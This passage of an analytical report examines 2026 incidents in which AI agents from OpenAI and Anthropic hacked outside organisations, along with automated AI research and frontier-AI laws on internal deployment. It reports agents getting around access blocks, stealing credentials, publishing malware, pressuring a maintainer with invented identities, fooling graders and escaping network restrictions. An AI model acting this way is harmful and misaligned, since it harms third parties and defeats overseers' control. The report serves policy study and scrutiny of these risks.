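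The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real, but that did not make it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the hosting site automatically removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but ended its attack when it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

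The one purely internal model behaved best. Three incidents are far too few to show that newer models are safer, as Anthropic accepts, but they don't support the idea that unreleased models behave especially badly. Anthropic thinks the cause was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This seems fair for the runs in which the model believed the target was simulated, but less so for Opus 4.7, which had worked out that the target was real.

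The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

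UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' filters. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the task looked impossible within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed strange traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no real-world harm from the behaviour, though they thought that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. On 4 August, the day UK AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation reported further cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the July attempts against outsiders succeeded.

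These tests are weaker evidence for the premise about release than the attack on Hugging Face, because UK AISI had obtained both models from their developers and neither model was secret. The tests do show that a version of a model without its public safeguards can reach outsiders who never agreed to deal with it.

### The Medicare portal

Unlike the agents in those tests, an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June had no instructions to hack anything. It was querying public websites for data on medicine spending as part of an internal test of research skills. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block.

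The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes the model as unreleased. The agent viewed non-public aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated.

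The delay alarmed the government more than the breach did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent entered the portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It did so by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws.

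Staff at the agency saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused part of the delay. OpenAI's reason for waiting was to establish the facts first. Kwon apologised at the inquiry in October and said it would have been better to pass on partial information.

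He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching its records. The review covers billions of runs, so such incidents are rare per run. But at that scale they can still happen regularly, and each one involves somebody outside the company.

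| Incident in 2026 | Systems involved | Known damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Unreleased OpenAI model | Agent viewed non-public statistics and file names | OpenAI found it in a later review |
| Hugging Face, July | Unreleased OpenAI model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol | Stolen credentials, private code and data | Hugging Face cut access, and OpenAI shut the agents down a week later |
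| Three organisations, from April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic model | Stolen credentials, exposed data, malicious software on 15 systems | Anthropic found them in a later review |
| UK AISI tests, July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No real-world harm found | A maintainer refused the code, and staff stopped the runs |

### How much the incidents prove

Unreleased systems have harmed people outside the companies that built them, so one part of the premise no longer rests on hypothetical cases. The harm consisted of stolen data and a great deal of work for security teams. This is far less severe than mass death, and no known incident involved an agent that set out to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

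The agents ran on OpenAI's hardware and did not establish themselves anywhere beyond its reach, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The July attack, four months later, was much larger than "small" suggests, but a determined effort stopped it.

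People helped limit the damage, though less than the Hugging Face case suggests. Agents entered the systems of five organisations in the table, and only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, and neither had Services Australia. In those cases the agents stopped because they had finished, run out of time or, once, realised their mistake. An agent that tried to stay would have had weeks before anyone looked for it.

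Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risk arises when technology comes into use. They could fairly say that each incident happened after somebody gave an agent tools, a network connection and a task, which in their terms was already careless deployment. The defences they prefer also helped, since a sceptical maintainer and a company's security team protected people who had no influence over OpenAI or Anthropic.

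The history of the July attack is harder to fit with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual trust. They expect an owner to switch off a misbehaving robot long before giving it an important job. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in front of staff in May and June, but OpenAI treated the behaviour as a series of technical faults and kept the agents running. The agents were taking a test rather than doing an important job, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover such problems safely at that stage.

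The two also think controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard. Some of the failures do look easy to avoid, such as Anthropic's open connection. But OpenAI had strong reasons to get containment right and still failed again. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had got past its network restrictions, and it now requires frontier training to take place in environments cut off from the internet.

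Drexler could point out that his services have bounded time and resources, whereas some of the July agents had budgets large enough to run for days on tasks they could not finish. OpenAI found that the agents that spent the most effort on reasoning drove the incident, so tighter budgets would probably have helped. He could add that Hugging Face defended itself with the help of an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and that his argument relies on this kind of widely available defence.

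On the other hand, the agents began as something like Drexler's services, with separate tasks and no permission to communicate, and they formed a group with a shared project. Drexler had conceded that closely linked services might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, but here the developer had not linked them. The defence was also easier than it would be against a hostile system. In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents tried to hide what they had done only from the automated grader, never from people.

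OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. Whether she is right depends on how quickly agents get better at hiding from people and surviving a shutdown. The July agents did not seriously attempt either.

### The debate about keeping models internal

The incidents have made developers more willing to hold models back. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. The decision protects the public from the product, but it does not delete the model or settle what OpenAI does with it.

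On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Her unnamed sources said the newest models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. No outsider has been able to check these claims, and readers can't tell from unnamed sources how widely their colleagues share their views.

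Neither company denied the debate in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow time for better security. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the options under discussion include a middle course in which companies would sell limited access for business, science and mathematics.

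Keeping a model internal would do little to prevent the kind of incident that happened in 2026. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic believes its own would have blocked what its models did. The testers ran the agents without those safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. A model that never leaves the company will still need such tests, and its developer will probably want to run them more often as the model becomes more capable.

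## Whether automated AI research could put one developer far ahead

A developer can keep its best model private and still use it to help build the next one. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, matters to the concentration argument because it might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. Paul Christiano otherwise doubted that a single project could overpower the world, but he made an exception for a sudden rise in the value of something like AI research capacity.

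Leads among AI developers are short at the end of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anyone who expects one developer to get far ahead has to explain why these gaps would widen, and the usual explanation is a feedback loop.

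### The feedback loop

AI models help researchers find training methods that produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the new model helps find the next improvement sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the extreme form of this process, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

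*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, was supported by METR, where Cunningham works. It measures software efficiency by how little computation developers need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. By 2026, matching GPT-2 took about a 700th of the computation it had taken in 2019.

But good ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down therefore depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

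Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. If a doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, each new doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so progress speeds up. If a doubling of effort yields only half a doubling of efficiency, each new doubling takes four times as much work, so progress slows because the doubled workforce needs twice as long.

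| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | First doubling takes | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The six-month starting point is invented. In the top row, the intervals shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite in under two years, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though machines do all the research, which is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" once a machine could design better machines.

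### Why computing power may break the loop

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the developer has a limited number. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and only about 10% on the final training runs of its models.

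In a ten-week project, people might spend six weeks writing code and analysing results and four waiting for experiments to finish. An AI system that did the six weeks' work four times as fast would cut the project to five and a half weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI did that work instantly, the project would still take four weeks. People can also be a bottleneck. Human review of code already limits the pace at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

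Whether automated AI research could put one developer far ahead depends heavily on whether better researchers can choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. One attempt to measure this used changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but its results were inconclusive.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computation, and AI finds a way to make only one more efficient. Even if that process came to need almost no computation, the total would only halve. Many new methods have also helped mainly in very large training runs, so a developer whose AI invented better algorithms might have to wait for enough chips to use them.

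There is also a slower financial feedback loop, in which better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. A developer that keeps its best model internal to protect its lead loses customer income that would help extend that lead, which is a difficulty for the concentration argument. The developer may be able to manage without that income for a few years, since investors have so far financed most of what these companies spend.

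### What a faster pace does to a lead

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rivals, and automating AI research then doubles the developer's pace for a year. It makes 24 months of ordinary progress while its rivals make 12, so it ends the year 16 months ahead. If its rivals double their pace at the same time, the lead stays at four months of ordinary progress.

In an intermediate case, the speed-up comes from the model's own ability. A rival should then get the same speed-up once its model is equally capable, which takes four months at the old pace.

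| Who speeds up | Leader's progress in a year | Rival's progress in a year | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 24 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| The rival, four months after the leader | 24 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| Both at once | 24 months | 24 months | 4 months |

In the middle row, the rival is four months behind the leader at both the start and the end of the year. But by the end, the leader makes eight months of ordinary progress in four months, so the gap in ability has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this effect, saying that companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in effective capability and power.

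At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a 16-month lead is about 19 points, slightly more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker with the newer model would badly outmatch defenders who had only the older one. But a lead of that size falls far short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the leader would have to keep accelerating for more than a year to reach it.

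### How much research AI does now

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on AI research automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large portions under close direction. None of the work measured was fully autonomous.

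Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a version of Claude rated the work before people checked the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

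Anthropic also had an interest in a high figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes how Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down because AI was starting to improve itself. The jump from almost nothing to a quarter in six months shouldn't be dismissed on those grounds, but they are a good reason for someone else to repeat the measurement.

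The index also measures who does the work but not how fast it goes. If Claude leads tasks that people already finished quickly, Anthropic gains little time. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but code is only one input to research, and nobody may have bothered to write much of that code by hand.

Estimates of the speed-up vary a lot. Engineers whom Anthropic surveyed about Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that it sped up their labour by a factor of about 1.55, and suggests that employees who had thought carefully about the question would say something closer to 1.5 than 4. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.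 By its own account, then, Anthropic has not yet matched the leader in the example above, which doubles its pace for a year.

OpenAI has made a similar kind of claim. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

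### Experiments with AI researchers

In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of the performance gap they were asked to close, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents worked about 800 hours in total and used $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, they put in about a tenth as many hours, so the comparison is better evidence of how much research a company can buy than of who is the better researcher.

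Agents did worse in a test run by outsiders. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the agents' work on both. A second run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two case studies are limited evidence, but they suggest that the hard part of the research is something other than the coding.

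The two results are compatible. When agents can measure a gap, they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises the score. Producing a study that convinces an expert requires judgement about what is worth doing, with no score to guide the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check, which would include making models run more efficiently but perhaps not designing new kinds of model. But AI's judgement may be catching up too. They cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

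### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test of whether AI progress could sustain itself without more staff or chips. Software efficiency has been tripling about once a year and research effort has grown at a similar rate, so they assume that doubling effort roughly doubles efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about seven points. For progress to sustain itself, the more capable model would then have to triple research effort, which comes to about 15% for each point.

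Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. Redwood's figure of a 1.55-fold gain works out to less than 3% a point.

This is reassuring about the present but less so about 2027 or 2028. The efficiency estimates date from 2024, and the research effort estimates leave out most of the recent growth in the use of coding agents. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and it would need to rise only from 9% to 15% to cross the threshold.

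Acceleration in the models' scores does not settle the matter either. *over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post on Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, points out how much they depend on where the analyst starts a new trend line. Progress on Epoch's index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it starts with Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview. The larger factor therefore rests on one jump of about eight points, which can come from a big training run as easily as from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

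*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. CSET concludes that outsiders may find it hard to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or to rule one out.

### OpenAI's forecast of an avalanche

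In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported a different kind of measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is better. A model that narrows the next fragment down to ten equally likely possibilities has a perplexity of ten. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity to track pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text before its developer trains it further for particular uses.

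GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had posed open problems in mathematics to its models for more than a year, and that a model that scored about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, and that "an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because checking a proof takes very little computing power, while testing an idea in AI research often requires training a model. Pachocki accepts that his field relies more on experiments but answers that its history is full of simple insights that people missed for years. If so, an AI could find many of them with little computing power. He also attributes most of the steep improvement of 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part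 to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

The perplexity figures are also limited, because they come from a dataset that OpenAI holds and reflect only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same although they were released nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the recent curve is an artefact of the measurement.

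OpenAI could also gain from the essay, since Pachocki uses the figures to propose limits that would apply to its competitors too. But publication gave those competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and his footnote on automation makes the company's progress look less dramatic than it could have.

Other forecasts vary widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median forecaster 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. A paper by 22 researchers, published on 28 September 2026, mentions tentative extrapolations according to which AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle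 of 2028. All these forecasts could be right, because Clark and the 22 researchers discuss automation, while METR asked about acceleration.

### Whether rivals would keep up

Supporters of the concentration argument think a feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could make one developer's internal system decisive. The argument holds only if the loop both sustains itself and is unavailable to the leader's rivals.

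The leading developers currently seem to have similar levels of research automation. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report heavy internal use of agents. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft's own base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between Microsoft's model and the OpenAI model that scored 0.76 is about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if equal steps on this scale mean equal progress, which Pachocki doubts near the bottom of the scale. These facts fit the middle row of the table on leads better than the top one. Developers of open-weight models trail by some four to seven months at hacking, and if automated research sped up progress, the same delay would also leave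 them further behind in ability.

Caution can also use up a lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". If a developer's pace had doubled, a complete six-week standstill would set it back by three months of ordinary progress, so the temptation to skip a pause grows as automated research speeds up. A company that refused every pause would be the most likely to get far ahead, and outsiders might not notice. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training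 run, so outsiders can't check that it moved.

### Drexler's services and the limits outside the laboratory

Eric Drexler expected AI to automate its own development without any single agent rewriting itself, and he has largely been right about how the companies work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that recursive improvement in general can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Anthropic has such an arrangement, in which people supervise thousands of agents and other software checks their work.

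A research loop made of many parts supports Drexler's case about safety in one way, because people can inspect or stop it at several places and a single bottleneck, such as code review, slows the whole loop. But the parts all belong to one company, which also owns the weights, the chips and the results. Spreading ownership more widely would protect everyone else, and nothing in the loop does that. If anything, a company has good reason to keep its research services private, as Drexler conceded when he allowed that automated research could open a large gap between the leader and the runner-up.

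Narayanan and Kapoor would look at what happens after the research. Cunningham and colleagues give their view some formal support by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy can use. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow kind. Software efficiency could therefore improve faster and faster while hospitals, factories and law firms saw little change, because AI lacked the data or understanding their work requires. Outside obstacles can also slow the research itself. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a developer that can't build data centres will eventually be unable to run enough experiments.

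How reassuring this is depends on which abilities turn out to be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. Hacking is much like that, since an agent can find out within minutes whether an attack on a test network worked. Growing a virus takes days or weeks in a laboratory, and faster chips don't speed that up. A developer whose automated research improved only narrow abilities might add very little to economic growth and still get far ahead of everyone else at hacking.

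## What laws and company rules cover, and what each view recommends

Under California law, Anthropic can use Model 2 inside the company without publishing a safety report on it. But it must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, normally every three months. This assumes Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train Model 2, which is very likely, though the company has not confirmed it.

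California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. They use the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Each law requires a company to have a "framework", its own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

| Law | Threshold (training operations) | Main duties | Purely internal use | Status in December 2026 |
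|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10^25, or a decision by the European Commission | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Disputed | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | Yes, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Yes, for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
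| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Yes, for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### The three state laws

SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI legislation, limits the term "frontier model" to models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. None of the bank's eight hundred models comes close to meeting this definition. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping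 the control of its developer or user.

These definitions closely match the concentration argument. They leave out the slow loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a pandemic designed using only a specialised biology model. But the California legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

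All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than for development or evaluation. Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos Preview when it gave selected defenders access, but it has not deployed Model 2. Under separate duties, a large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the people and software overseeing it. The quarterly summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn about an internal model while everyone else depends on what the company chooses to publish.

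These duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. Safe Superintelligence plans no product before it builds a superintelligence, so it may not have that much revenue before then. Such a company could train the most capable model in the world and use it only in-house, and these states would not require a framework or a summary from it, though it would still have to report serious incidents. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If the concentration argument is right, that change was a mistake.

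The rules on incidents are also narrow. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's agents did try to fool an automated grader, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside the definition. Even when an incident qualifies, these laws require the developer to tell the authorities but not the organisation its model attacked.

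### Company rules with legal force

Frontier developers wrote safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before any state required them. The state laws make these frameworks binding, but each company still chooses what level of capability it considers concerning and what it will do when a model reaches that level.

Under the text that the New York State Senate published, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums are a tenth of what the law originally allowed. A company that spends $50 billion a year spends $3 million in about half an hour, so the fine itself is unlikely to change its decisions, though bad publicity or a lawsuit by investors might.

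A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI writes its new rule about keeping frontier training off the internet into its framework, ignoring the rule will break California law, whereas it can quietly drop a rule that remains an internal policy. The laws therefore let careful companies bind themselves, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

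The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further. It requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show it unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties but doesn't have to test the models, so a company could pass by fully following a weak framework.

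Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold, and its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, though nobody has released the full new text. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which improves the state laws' prospects but doesn't guarantee their survival. The White House has fought similar legislation, calling a Utah bill with the same threshold "unfixable" even though a Republican had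 written it. That bill died in the state senate.

### Europe and the word "deploy"

It is not clear whether a developer that crosses the EU AI Act's threshold can avoid the resulting duties by never releasing the model.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the EU and the United States to see whether words such as "deploy" could include internal use, and found that in most cases they could. Three federal bills and one Vermont bill defined a deployer as someone who uses or operates an AI system "for internal use", among other things. Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined deploying as using a high-risk system. Stix and colleagues stress that they are describing what the words could mean, not recommending a creative interpretation.

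The three state laws, which came after their review, define "deploy" narrowly and deal with internal use separately. This is probably better, because a broad definition helps little if the duties attached to it address other problems. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI company that uses its own system to assign work to its engineers. Under a Washington state bill, the company could be liable if the system discriminated between engineers. That rule would not help if the system copied its own weights out of the company.

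The EU Act covers systems that a provider "places on the market" or "puts into service", and its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. Stix and colleagues infer that the Act can cover internal deployment. But that definition applies to AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, so a developer could argue that its internal agents are still part of development. The Act's preamble supports both sides. It says that the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers, but also that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

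Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memorandum the organization has since written, which argues that the Act does cover internal deployment and discusses exceptions and objections. This conclusion is plausible, especially for a model that helps run a company's public products. It is least plausible for a model like Model 2 if Anthropic uses it only for research, which is the situation that matters most to the concentration argument.

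### What a compute threshold catches and misses

A compute threshold is useful because a company knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends replacing the measure itself if it stops working. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, and the review must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

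The threshold of 10^26 operations currently covers only a handful of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Dangerous biology models aren't covered, because even the largest took about 10^24 operations to train and because they aren't general. Lowering the threshold wouldn't cover them unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a foundation model. The EU rules have the same gap because they also apply only to general-purpose models.

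Efficient new models are harder to regulate because the computation needed for a given ability falls every year. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate, software efficiency triples each year, so an ability that first needs 10^26 operations needs about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Soon after that, the requirement also drops below the European threshold. A regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold by two-thirds every year, but would then be regulating many more companies, most of them with little money and no wish to do harm. Distillation adds to the problem, because the state laws count the computation used to train and modify a model, but apparently not the computation used to train a stronger model whose answers it learned from.

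The threshold also doesn't account for what a developer does with a model after training. It is the same for two copies of a model as for 30,000, and for a model in a chat window as for one that can launch training runs. It also doesn't distinguish agents that can talk to each other, as those in the July attack could, from the same number working alone. A company could connect several models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and the combined system would fall outside the state laws.

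The thresholds are a poor list of everything dangerous, but they still work well for deciding which companies have to answer questions, provided those questions also cover copies, permissions and tools.

### What each view would change

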